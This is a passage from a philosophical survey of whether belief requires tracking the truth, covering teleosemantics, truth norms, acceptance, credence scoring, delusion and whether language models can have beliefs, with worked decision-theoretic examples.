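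Another objection comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson, which walks to his house and appears to write philosophy. The duplicate has neither evolved nor learned anything, so its states have no functions and, on Millikan's theory, it has no beliefs. Papineau replies that he is explaining what belief actually is, as chemists explained what water is, and that he need not cover imaginary cases. The reply is fair, but it still seems odd to deny beliefs to a duplicate that, from the first shower onwards, would take an umbrella when it rained and leave it when it was dry. If Dretske is right about learning, the duplicate would soon acquire its first belief.

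### Responding to evidence

Some beliefs are about things that never change. Seventeen is always prime, so any permanent state a person was in, whatever its cause, would covary perfectly with that fact. A person who actually believes that seventeen is prime differs in how she would respond to a calculation. If a friend claimed to have found a factor, she would check the multiplication and change her mind if it worked. This suggests requiring instead that a belief become stronger with evidence for its content and weaker with evidence against it.

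People who have been misled can still meet the requirement. For centuries astronomers believed, based on careful observation, that the sun moves round the earth. This belief was false throughout and did not vary with the facts, which stayed the same, but new observations eventually changed it. The woman next to the film studio also meets the requirement, as would someone who had spent her whole life in a perfect simulation.

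The requirement that a state respond to evidence is stricter about animals that cannot learn. In the philosophers' version of the frog story, the frog keeps snapping at pellets however many it swallows, so its state does not respond to the evidence that they are not food. (Actual frogs can learn to leave some prey alone.) The requirement is also difficult to apply to one state at a time, because what counts as evidence depends on what else the believer thinks. For example, a wet window is evidence of rain for someone who does not know that the window cleaner has just been there.

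Responding to evidence also does not distinguish belief from every other attitude. As clouds gather, a person's fear that it will rain grows and their hope for a dry afternoon fades. In these cases, though, the person's belief about the weather seems to change first and cause the change in fear or hope.

### Truth as an aim or a norm

In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams said that beliefs aim at truth, and used this to explain why people cannot believe things at will. A woman offered a fortune to believe on a dry day that it was raining could say that it was, and she might find a hypnotist, but she could not simply decide to believe it. Even if she could, she would know that she had acquired the belief regardless of whether it was true, so she could hardly regard it as a belief.

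David Velleman held that to believe something is to regard it as true with the aim of getting the matter right. He thought the person need not have this aim in mind, as long as the parts of her mind that form and revise the state regulate it for truth. Ralph Wedgwood instead described a norm that is essential to belief, which is that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true. He held that this norm explains why people ought to be rational in forming beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nishi Shah and Velleman made the related claim that anyone who thinks of an attitude as a belief thereby thinks of it as subject to this norm. They pointed out that when a person wonders whether to believe that it is raining, she answers by finding out whether it is raining.

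A norm of truth allows for error, since a state could be subject to it without ever being true, just as someone who breaks the speed limit every day is still subject to the limit. But it is a weak account of tracking, because a norm by itself does not connect the state with anything. It also applies to more than belief. A quiz contestant's guess that Canberra is the capital of Australia is correct if and only if Canberra is the capital, yet she may not believe it. Velleman's version handles this case better, because nothing in her regulates the guess once she has made it.

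Schnurr (2017) distinguishes four views on which belief is essentially normative. Two locate the norm in the state of believing or in the concept of belief, and two rely on the believer's aim or on a function. The last view ties norms to functions, but it is possible to accept one without the other. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that no special kind of norm applies to beliefs. He holds that there are good reasons to have true beliefs, but that these are moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic. A man who wants milk has a reason to be right about what is in his fridge, but none to be right about how many blades of grass are in his lawn. For Papineau, a false belief has failed at something, as a faulty heart has, but nobody has broken a rule by holding it.

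### Belief, acceptance and imagination

The best reason to think belief needs a connection with truth, as well as a role in guiding action, is that other attitudes guide action too.

In 1992, Michael Bratman used the term "acceptance" for taking something for granted in one's planning. In his example, he thinks a chair and a tall ladder are both very likely to be sound, and equally so. He accepts that the chair is sound and sits on it without a thought. Because a fall from the ladder would be much worse, he doesn't accept that it is sound and checks it before climbing. People also accept things they think unlikely. Someone planning to build a house may budget as if every cost will come out at the top of the builder's estimate, though she would bet against it if offered the chance.

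While she plans, her acceptance of the high costs guides her much as a belief would. It combines with her goals and leads her to choose a cheaper kitchen. But it isn't a belief, because it can change without new evidence about the cost. If she learns that running out of money would be less serious than she feared, she may stop assuming the worst. A belief about the cost should respond to evidence about the cost, and should be the same whether she is planning or betting.

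Expected utility theory can explain some of these cases without treating acceptance as a separate attitude. If someone has a credence of 0.99 that the ladder is sound but a great deal to lose if it isn't, checking it has higher expected utility. But the house builder reasons from a single cost figure that she does not believe, rather than working through every possible cost and its probability. So at least some acceptances seem to be real states that guide what people do.

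Imagination can also guide action without tracking the truth, though more briefly. A child who pretends that a box is a boat climbs in, rows, and warns her brother about the sharks. Velleman argued from games of this kind that imagining something can move a person in the same way as believing it, and that what distinguishes belief must therefore be its regulation for truth. He probably overstates the similarity, because the child also knows that she is in a box on a carpet, and this knowledge governs much of what she does. For example, she doesn't panic when her brother falls overboard. Still, we could not tell from her rowing alone whether she was pretending or believed she was at sea. We could tell by showing her that the floor was dry, since this would undermine a belief but would not stop the game.

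### Accuracy for credences

A credence of 0.7 in rain is neither true nor false. It can still be closer to or further from the truth, if we count the truth as 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the square of this distance:

penalty = (v − r)²

Here r is the number the forecaster reports, and v is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Suppose the woman's credence in rain is 0.7. The table gives the penalty for three numbers she might report. The last column is the average of the two penalties, weighted by her credences of 0.7 and 0.3.

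| Number reported | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it is dry | Penalty she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Whatever her credence, she expects the lowest penalty if she reports it accurately. If her credence is p and she reports r, the penalty she expects is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when r equals p. This result depends on squaring the distance between her report and the outcome. If the penalty were the distance itself, then with a credence of 0.7 she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so she would do better to exaggerate.

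The Brier penalty gives her a reason to report her credence honestly, but that does not make the credence a good one. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that the moon landings were faked also expects a penalty of 0.21. To see whether a person's credences track the truth, we have to compare many of them with what happens.

A forecaster's probabilities can match how often it rains without tracking the weather on a particular day. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, one forecaster reports 0.3 every day. Another looks at the sky and reports 0.5 on half the days, when it rains half the time, and 0.1 on the rest, when it rains a tenth of the time. Both would meet Ramsey's standard for habits of belief, since their numbers match the frequency of rain. But the first forecaster reports 0.3 whatever the weather, so that report is hardly a belief about today in particular. The average squared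 error is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.17 for the one who looks at the sky.

### Charity

Interpretationists build the connection with truth into the way we attribute beliefs. Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out from scratch what Kurt, a speaker of an unknown language, means. Kurt tends to hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, so the interpreter concludes that the sentence means that it is raining. But this follows only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. If he were always wrong, the same observations would suggest that the sentence means that it is dry. Since the interpreter has no independent way to find out what Kurt believes, he has to assume that Kurt is right about most things and use that assumption to work out what his sentences mean. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

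Davidson claimed that mistakes make sense only against a background of true belief, and he drew the strong conclusion that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. He accepted that people are sometimes wrong. If a companion sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl, he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We decide between these explanations by considering which fits better with everything else he says.

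If we apply charity crudely, we can misread what people mean. The woman next to the film studio says that it is raining when the rain machine is on. It is much more plausible that she means rain and the machine has fooled her than that she calls any water falling past a window "rain", even though the second reading would make her right.

David Lewis's version of the principle, from his 1974 paper on interpretation, gives the better answer. On his version, we should attribute to a person the beliefs we would have had if we had lived her life and had her evidence and training. Anyone who had moved in beside the studio without knowing about the machine would have made the same mistake, so we can attribute it to her. Lewis's principle therefore concerns directly whether beliefs are reasonable responses to evidence, and only indirectly whether they are true.

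Lewis's principle also supports using the forecast a woman has read, as well as her choices, to work out her credence in rain. It is less clear what to say about someone whose beliefs no reasonable person with her evidence would have.

### Delusion and religious credence

People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a husband or wife. In 1979 Michael Alexander and colleagues described a man who, after a head injury, insisted that near-identical doubles had replaced his wife and children. He agreed with his interviewer that the story was hard to believe, and said he would have trouble believing it himself if somebody else told it to him, but he still insisted it was true. If beliefs must respond to evidence, he seems not to have believed what he said.

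Some philosophers accept this. Gregory Currie suggested that people with delusions imagine something and mistake their imagining for a belief. Many Capgras patients never call the police or look for the missing relative, but some do act on the delusion, a few of them violently, and they sincerely assert it. Capgras patients also seem to lose the bodily response that people normally have to a familiar face, so a man may see that a woman looks just like his wife and still feel that something is wrong. That feeling is evidence of a sort for the delusion, though "She is an impostor" is a terrible explanation of it.

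Neil Van Leeuwen argues that a much more common state, which he calls religious credence, is not belief either. By "credence" he does not mean a degree of belief. According to him, a factual belief, such as the belief that there is a step at the door, guides a person in every setting and changes in response to evidence, while religious credence is stronger in some settings than in others and does not change in response to evidence. Part of his evidence comes from Madagascar, where Rita Astuti and Paul Harris asked Vezo villagers whether a dead man could still do things like remember and hear. The villagers were more likely to say that he could after hearing a story that mentioned his tomb and the rites for the ancestors than after one that described his illness and death. Van Leeuwen concludes that religious credence is closer to make-believe, which people can take very seriously.

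Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne reply that many religious people act on their doctrines in every setting, even with terrible consequences, as when parents refuse medicine for a dying child because they are sure that prayer will work. It is hard to see what would count as belief if this does not. Van Leeuwen's description may well be true of some people who recite a creed on Sundays, but the fact that a doctrine is religious does not determine which attitude a person has toward it.

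Grace Helton defends the requirement in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*. She argues that a person ought to revise a belief when strong evidence counts against it, and that a person ought to do something only if she can. It follows that a state she cannot revise is not a belief. Helton requires only the ability to revise, which people often fail to use. A father who dismisses all evidence against his son may still be able to change his mind.

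Her argument depends on which kind of "ought" applies to belief. The kind that applies to a person who owes money perhaps does imply ability. But a malformed heart ought to pump blood, in the sense that this is what hearts are for, even though it can't. If beliefs ought to respond to evidence in that sense, a delusion that nothing could shift might still be a belief, though a defective one. This seems the better description of the man with the duplicate family. Most of his beliefs, including those about what other people would find credible, responded to evidence in the usual way. The delusion guided what he said, and it was about matters on which he had once been easy to correct.

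On this view, truth tracking applies first to a kind of state in a system, and an individual state can belong to that kind without tracking much. A delusion can therefore count as a belief, but this reasoning does not extend to a system in which every state is like a delusion. If nothing in a creature had ever responded to evidence or covaried with the facts, we would have no healthy cases to compare the defective ones with.

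### Is truth a norm for a language model?

Whether any state of a language model could track the truth depends a good deal on what we mean by tracking. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey several theories of representation, including ones based on information and on function, and argue that language models satisfy important conditions of each. But representing something isn't enough for believing it, because imaginings and guesses also represent things.

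Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors grant that a model may represent things, and consider whether truth is the standard of correctness for any of its representations. In a paper they revised in November 2025, they argue that it generally is not if the model has only learned to predict text. Most of the text may be true, but its truth is incidental to the model's function. They think truth may be the standard if developers deliberately choose true text, train the model further to be truthful, or connect it to a camera whose images affect its internal states. They acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they think is true, and that a camera shows only how things look, though our own senses raise a similar problem.

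They conclude that a model with the function of being truthful ought to be consistent, because contradictory claims cannot all be true. Without that function, a model that contradicts itself may simply have learned well from the internet, which is full of contradictions.

Hofweber and his co-authors also propose a way to assign such a model credences. When the model is asked whether P is true, its credence in P is the total probability it gives to all the ways of saying yes, divided by the total it gives to all the ways of saying yes or no. If the ways of saying yes total 0.72 and the ways of saying no total 0.08, with the other 0.2 going to evasions, the credence is 0.72/0.8, or 0.9. They point out that this method would not work for a model that had learned to lie. It also yields a number for any model that can answer the question, including models that, on their view, have no beliefs,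 so the number does not show that a model has beliefs.

Flowerman reaches a more negative conclusion in *AI, LLMs, and the Normativity of Belief* (2026). She argues that language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs or intentions if belief has a norm, whether that norm is a trivial consequence of what belief is or something more substantial. Her argument does not challenge Papineau's view that there are no norms of belief, but it conflicts with the view of Hofweber and his co-authors that the right training could make truth a standard for a model's states. Much depends on whether a norm can apply to a state just because of what the state is for, or only to a subject with further abilities, such as recognising its own mistakes.

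A model trained only on prediction might still have the function of being truthful. Natural selection preserved the magnets in bacteria because indicating the direction of deep water kept the bacteria alive, even though selection did not aim at truth. Training likewise preserves whatever improves a model's predictions, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system can track the truth as a means to another goal. If a network distinguishes true sentences from false ones, and training kept this distinction because it helped with prediction, then on Millikan's theory the distinction has a function much as the magnet does, whatever the developers intended.

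But a language model raises a version of the frog's problem. In most of the text it learns from, what people commonly write is also true, just as the small dark moving things in the frog's pond were also flies. A state that helped the model predict text could therefore have the function of detecting what is true or of detecting what people commonly write. To find out which, one would have to look at how the model handles claims that are widely repeated but false.

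## When a system pursuing other goals needs true beliefs

Training rewards a language model for predicting text. Some critics would say that a system with that job has no use for the truth and so cannot be sensitive to it. They would conclude that we don't need to examine a model to find out whether it detects what is true or only what people commonly write.

### The argument from next-word prediction

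If we give a language model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably reply "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that we have really asked which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human writing. We ask the same sort of question when we give the model "Twinkle twinkle" and it replies "little star". The first reply states a historical fact and the second completes a line of a nursery rhyme, but only the people reading the replies make use of that difference.

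Shanahan distinguishes the "bare-bones" model, which only assigns probabilities to the next word, from a chatbot built around it. He says the bare-bones model does not really know anything. Perhaps it knows, in a sense, that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but this is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, one can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle twinkle little" does not state a fact that anyone could know.

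Shanahan also considers the objection that a network trained on enough text might have developed internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs, because such mechanisms help it predict. He answers that, whatever these mechanisms are, they "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the words the model predicts. He allows that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but anyone who said Wikipedia knows where Burundi is would be speaking figuratively.

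Before proposing their standards for belief representations, Levinstein and Herrmann discussed this argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), together with a 2021 argument by Emily Bender and colleagues. Bender and her colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to probabilities, without reference to their meaning. They said its text could not rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

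Shanahan later wished he had expressed himself more carefully. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies having meant that a model is "just" a predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He meant to say when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word is misleading for a completely passive system, and less so as developers give a system senses, tools and a body. The argument from prediction is therefore not quite his view, but many of his sentences from 2022 suggest it, and it deserves an answer.

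### Objectives and means

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument rests on a confusion between a system's goal and how it achieves that goal. A model's output is a prediction about words, but being able to tell truth from falsehood might be very useful for making that prediction. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit but still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to decide what to buy.

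Suppose a text contains "37 × 48 =" and the model has never seen this multiplication before. The best way to predict what comes next is to calculate the product, 1,776, because people who write out multiplications usually get them right. A system that makes its prediction by multiplying is sensitive to a fact about numbers, even though Shanahan can still say that the question was about which characters are likely to follow.

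The investor is an imperfect parallel because she obviously has beliefs already and profit is her own goal. By contrast, predicting text is the objective of the training process, and the resulting network may have no goals at all. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) used a closer parallel, natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants. Truth is not part of that objective, but natural selection still produced humans, who track the truth in some domains at least some of the time.

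Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, question why our description of what a model does should stop at prediction. A determined critic could say that a model only crunches numbers and does not even predict words. If we reject that description because it leaves out something important about the system, we may have similar reasons to include more than prediction in ours.

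These replies show that a system can track the truth while pursuing another objective, but not that any particular system does. Selection for reproduction also produced oak trees, which have no beliefs about the weather. W. V. Quine joked that creatures whose inductions always fail show a "praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind", but oaks reproduce without making any inductions. We therefore need to know when a system achieves its objective better with true beliefs than without them.

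### When a cue is worth following

Levinstein and Herrmann cite several philosophers, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Elliott Sober, who have modeled when an agent should learn about its surroundings before it acts. The simplest such models compare an animal that responds to a cue with one that always does the same thing.

Suppose a water flea can grow a protective spine. The spine is worth having in a pond with predators, which we can call state 1, and a waste of food in a pond without them, which is state 2. The flea can smell predators, though not perfectly. The model needs five numbers:

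- p is the probability that there are predators.
- V₁ is what the flea gains in state 1 by having a spine rather than not.
- V₂ is what it gains in state 2 by not having one.
- r₁ is the probability that it smells predators if they are there.
- r₂ is the probability that it smells nothing if they are not.

If we measure gains from what the flea would get by always having the wrong body, the three strategies have these average gains:

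- Always grow a spine: pV₁
- Never grow one: (1 − p)V₂
- Follow the smell: pr₁V₁ + (1 − p)r₂V₂

Following the smell is better than always growing a spine if (1 − p)r₂V₂ is greater than p(1 − r₁)V₁. In other words, what the flea saves in safe ponds must outweigh what it loses by missing predators. Following the smell is better than never growing a spine if pr₁V₁ is greater than (1 − p)(1 − r₂)V₂. We can divide both conditions by (1 − p)V₂ and write k for pV₁/((1 − p)V₂), which compares how much is at stake on average in the two states. The flea should then follow the smell only if

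(1 − r₂)/r₁ < k < r₂/(1 − r₁)

Suppose that nine ponds in ten have predators, that the stakes are equal, and that the smell is accurate 80 per cent of the time in both kinds of pond. Then k is 9, but the smell is worth following only if k is between 0.25 and 4. A flea that follows the smell has the right body in 80 per cent of cases, while one that always grows a spine has it in 90 per cent, so the flea does better to ignore the smell even though it is a fairly good cue.

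The smell does carry information, since the probability of predators falls from 0.9 to about 0.69 if the flea smells nothing. But this is still well above one half, so a flea that could work it out would grow a spine anyway. Its credence would change with the evidence without ever affecting its behavior, so natural selection would not act to preserve that credence.

The same smell can be useful for a different decision. Suppose the flea must also choose each evening whether to feed near the surface, where food is plentiful and predators rarely catch anything in the dark. Staying deep when there are no predators might then lose the flea four times as much as feeding among them. With V₂ four times V₁, k is 2.25, which is inside the range. Following the smell gains 1.04 times V₁ on average, compared with 0.9 times V₁ for the best fixed policy.

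The model so far takes the reliability of the smell as given and assumes that only wrong decisions harm the flea. Godfrey-Smith drops both assumptions in *The signal detection model*, a chapter of his 1996 book on the function of mind in nature. If the flea could grow a better sense organ that was right 95 per cent of the time, following the smell would be better than always growing a spine, even with k at 9. But the flea would have the right body in only five more cases in a hundred, so growing the organ would still leave it worse off if the drawbacks outweighed that benefit.

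### Better safe than sorry

A false belief sometimes seems to serve an animal better than a true one, even when the animal must respond to its surroundings. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich gives the example of an animal whose varied diet includes some poisonous foods. The animal misses a meal if it wrongly concludes that a food is poisonous, but it may die if it wrongly concludes that a food is safe. Natural selection may therefore favour an animal that believes food to be poisonous on very slight evidence, even though most of these beliefs are false. Stich explains that selection depends only on reproductive success, not on truth.

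Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, follows Christopher Stephens in calling this the "better safe than sorry" argument, and illustrates it with two mice. The first runs away whenever anything approaches, including the shadow of a plane. The second runs only once it can smell a cat and see whiskers. The first mouse's state is usually wrong, but it survives an encounter with a cat that has no whiskers, which kills the second mouse.

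Part of the disagreement is about the word "reliable". Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two measures: how often a cat is present when the mouse's state signals one, and how often the state signals a cat when one is present. The jumpy mouse does badly on the first and very well on the second. Nanay points out that animals usually have to give up some of one to get more of the other, and that the best balance depends on where they live. If running away used a lot of energy and food was scarce, the jumpy mouse would starve first.

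A forager can be cautious without exaggerating the risk. Suppose a certain kind of berry is poisonous with probability 0.05, and that eating a good one gains 4 while eating a poisonous one loses 100. An alarmist forager, whose credence that the berry is poisonous is 0.5, leaves it alone. An accurate forager, whose credence is 0.05, also leaves it alone, because the possible loss is so large that the expected value of eating the berry is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2.

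Now suppose the foragers get a remedy that reduces the loss from poison to 20. Eating a berry now gains 3.8 − 1, or 2.8, on average. The accurate forager eats and is better off. The alarmist expects to gain 2 and lose 10, so he still doesn't eat the berry.

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, give the example of crossing the road. We look both ways even when we are almost sure nothing is coming, for the same reason that Bratman checks a ladder he thinks is sound. They suggest that evolution could often produce a cautious policy for action without changing the animal's beliefs.

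Stich's argument has more force against an animal whose beliefs are all or nothing and which acts directly on them. The most accurate belief such an animal can have about these berries is that they are safe, which is right nineteen times in twenty. When the loss is 100, an animal that acts on this belief loses an average of 1.2 per berry, so it would do better to believe that the berries are unsafe, even though this is usually false. To be both cautious and accurate, it must be able to represent a small risk as small and a large loss as large, and combine the two. Many animals may be unable to do this. But it is also less clear that their alarm states are false beliefs, since a state that only makes a mouse run could mean either that there is a cat or that there may be one.

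The forager's exaggeration does more harm if he uses the same belief for other purposes. Suppose he also wants poison for his arrows. Preparing a berry loses him 1, and he gains 5 if it is poisonous. The accurate forager expects to lose 0.75, so he looks for a better plant. The alarmist expects to gain 1.5. His exaggeration was a safe mistake when he was deciding what to eat, but now it leads him to boil the berries and hunt with arrows that are probably harmless.

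Nanay thinks that one kind of representation has to be correct wherever an animal lives. To pick an apple, the animal must represent where it is, how big it is and roughly how much it weighs. Even the jumpy mouse has to be right about where its hole is. Nanay argues that for such properties one kind of reliability brings the other, because an animal that seldom misses any position will seldom be wrong about position. This is true on average, but it can fail for a position that rarely occurs. Suppose one apple in a hundred hangs directly overhead, and the animal gets the position right nine times in ten wherever the apple is. If all its mistakes about the other apples place them overhead, only about one in twelve of its "overhead" representations will be correct. Nanay also thinks these representations are very different from beliefs, so his argument better supports the claim that animals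 need true representations to control their movements than the claim that they need true beliefs.

### Adaptive misbelief

Stich also describes a man who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7.45. He catches it, and it crashes. If he had believed that it left at 8.45, he would have missed it and lived. Stich accepts that such cases are very unusual. McKay and Dennett note that natural selection cannot act on single strokes of luck, so they look for false beliefs that regularly benefit the people who hold them.

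They set aside beliefs that result from a breakdown, such as delusions after a brain injury. They also distinguish a false belief that is useful in itself from one that a useful but biased system happens to produce. For example, a smoke detector that goes off too easily is better than one that misses fires, but nobody benefits from the false alarms, and people would prefer a detector that caught every fire without them. By this test, many of a cautious animal's errors are only by-products.

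A steady source of false signals may also lose its effect. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down are almost helpless at first, but within days they move about easily because they have learned to use the signals differently. If the rest of a system can learn, it can correct for a consistent error. For a useful misbelief to last, something must prevent this correction.

The best candidates that McKay and Dennett find are positive illusions, such as an exaggerated view of one's own abilities or prospects. Most people rate themselves above average in honesty, intelligence and driving. Some of the evidence that such illusions are useful comes from a study by Reed and colleagues of gay men diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, in the late 1980s. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of their death typically died nine months earlier than men who scored low. The difference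 remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and self-reported health.

This is suggestive, but the men may have noticed signs of decline that those measures missed, in which case their illness caused their realism. We also can't infer much from longer survival with AIDS about how many descendants such optimism would have produced in the past. McKay and Dennett favour the explanation that positive illusions reduce the body's response to stress. If so, the belief helps by calming the believer, even if it never affects a choice. But a patient who used the same belief to decide whether to take his medicine might die sooner.

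Illusions about other people are different, because they may help by changing what the believer does. In a study by Wenger and Fowers, 86 per cent of parents rated their own child as having more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggest that this kind of bias may help keep parents devoted, although the study only linked the ratings to how satisfied people were with being parents. Even a devoted parent has to be right about whether the child has a fever and where the medicine is. False beliefs seem most likely to be useful when their effects are narrow, as with a flattering opinion that affects little except how hard someone tries.

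Evolution may not have produced accurate beliefs even where they would be best. Feldman rejects some of Stich's criticisms of the claim that evolution must have made us rational, but he still holds that natural selection need not favour reliable ways of forming beliefs. He adds that even if rational ways of forming beliefs are an advantage, it does not follow that we have those ways.

### What helps a system predict text

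A language model's predictions can play the same role as the forager's decisions. The fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia helps to predict the next word in an atlas, in quiz answers and in a letter from someone flying out to work for the Australian government. A fixed response is enough to continue "Twinkle twinkle", and a model that stored one would be like the flea that always grows a spine. But when a fact matters to many kinds of text, including texts the model has never seen, a single state that it can use in all of them has a clear advantage over a separate response for each.

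A model can still have this advantage when its training text contains false statements. If a writer thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the best prediction is "Sydney", and the model can make it by combining information about Australia with information about the writer, much as a person's belief combines with different desires on different days. Both kinds of information help the model predict a story in which a character says "Sydney" and her teacher corrects her.

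The more serious difficulty is that a record of what most people write would often predict text as well as true beliefs would. The pressure for truth in particular comes from texts in which common opinion is a poor guide, such as new sums, reports of experiments with surprising results and articles that correct popular errors. We cannot tell from the training objective alone how much of the text is like this, or whether a network of a given size can take advantage of it. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Their own attempts to read a model's beliefs off its activations had failed, but they proposed increasing the pressure for truth, for example by asking the model to think hard about a sentence before looking for signs that it represents the sentence as true.

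The pressure also depends on training after the first phase. If people then reward the model for telling them what they want to hear, a state that tracks their opinions will help it more than one that tracks the facts. But a program that relies on a missing file will fail even if everyone who writes about the file says it is there. If a system can run programs and training rewards it for getting them to work, and it has to use information about the file to write one program, repair another and report what went wrong, a state that tracks whether the file exists will serve it better than a record of what people say.

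## Whether guiding action and tracking truth are enough for belief

A thermostat seems to meet both requirements. A metal strip inside it bends as the room cools, so the strip's shape varies with the temperature, and when it bends far enough it switches on the boiler. The thermostat can also misrepresent the room's temperature, for example if someone lights a candle on the shelf below. The dial setting serves as a kind of goal. In a room at 18 degrees, the boiler comes on if the dial is set to 20 and stays off if it is set to 16. Yet few people think a thermostat believes anything. If they are right, either belief requires something more, or a thermostat doesn't guide action and track truth in the relevant sense.

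### The thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, credited a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He did this partly to be provocative. In his view, a good ascription gives a system beliefs that are fairly consistent, include their obvious consequences, change sensibly with what the system observes, and make its behaviour rational given its goals. It should also include no more beliefs than it needs, which is why stones get none. The thermostat does well on consistency, observation and action, but it does no reasoning. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes the room is too cold.

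Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, pointed out that we could describe almost anything as having beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't move, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The thermostat is a slightly better case, though an engineer who understands its metal strip learns nothing more about the thermostat by attributing beliefs to it.

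It is also unclear what a thermostat's beliefs would be about. Dennett notes that the same control mechanism, connected to a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism is specifically about heat. He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so that we can tell it how cold we are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and to check the draught-proofing. Each addition gives its state more possible causes and uses, and makes the device harder to use elsewhere without rebuilding it. Eventually we can hardly avoid saying that it has beliefs about the temperature of this room, though Dennett sees no sharp line between devices that have beliefs and those that don't.

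Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees that the difference is one of degree but thinks the thermostat has no beliefs at all. Under his "unity condition", we may explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if this groups together episodes that otherwise have little in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement account for everything it does, so we don't need to say that it wants food. Another animal might dig, climb or give chase, in response to a smell one day and a sound the next. These episodes belong together because, in each case, the animal does something that would be likely to get it food in surroundings like these. Bennett words the condition this way to allow for mistakes.

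Bennett seems right about the simple thermostat. All of its behaviour follows from a rule linking the temperature, the dial and the switch. Its state can combine with only one goal and with no other beliefs. The thermostat is therefore a weak counterexample to the claim that guiding action and tracking truth are enough for belief, though it shows that guiding action has to mean more than operating a switch.

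### States below belief

The problem is sharper for some states inside people, who certainly have beliefs as well. Bela Julesz showed people two identical squares of random black and white dots, 100 rows by 100 columns, one to each eye. They saw a flat pattern. When he moved a block of dots sideways in one square, they saw the block float in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction. Since the dots were random, neither square alone gave any sign of depth, so the visual system must have registered how far apart the matching dots were in the two eyes. Whatever state registered this varied with the facts and affected what people said they saw, but they could not report the state itself.

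In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) used "subdoxastic", roughly "below belief", for states that help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. One of his examples is whatever stores the grammar of a person's language. A speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks.

Stich thinks we refuse to call these states beliefs for two reasons. First, people normally have conscious access to their beliefs. A cooperative adult can tell us what she believes about something if we ask, and even if she keeps quiet, the answer usually comes to mind. Second, beliefs are inferentially integrated, which means that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that English has the rule, she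 is likely to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only one that her mind uses to understand speech, she may follow it all her life without drawing any conclusion about Chomsky.

This isolation also works in the other direction. If a trustworthy person told one of Julesz's subjects that the dots were displaced, or she read it off an instrument, she could come to believe it. That belief would not produce the state in her visual system, so it would not make a flat pattern look deep.

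A third example helps separate the two reasons. In the 1960s E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl that were identical except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men found her more attractive in that one but generally couldn't say how the photographs differed. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had asked, so we can't easily use lack of access to deny that the state registering the pupils was a belief. The state was more clearly isolated from what the men believed, since a man who had noticed that her earlobes were also larger would not have concluded that several of her features were enlarged unless he first became aware of the pupils.

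Gilbert Harman argued in 1973 that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. Since he also held that we infer only from beliefs, he concluded that retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich is willing to suppose that something very like inference takes place in vision, but he takes this to show that states other than beliefs can take part in inference. Harman also had trouble saying what a perceiver believes when light strikes her retina. She need not know that she has a retinal nerve, and Harman suggested that the content might be impossible to put into words. Stich holds that the state can have an ordinary content, such as that one dot is further to the left than another, without the perceiver believing it.

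### Integration and generality

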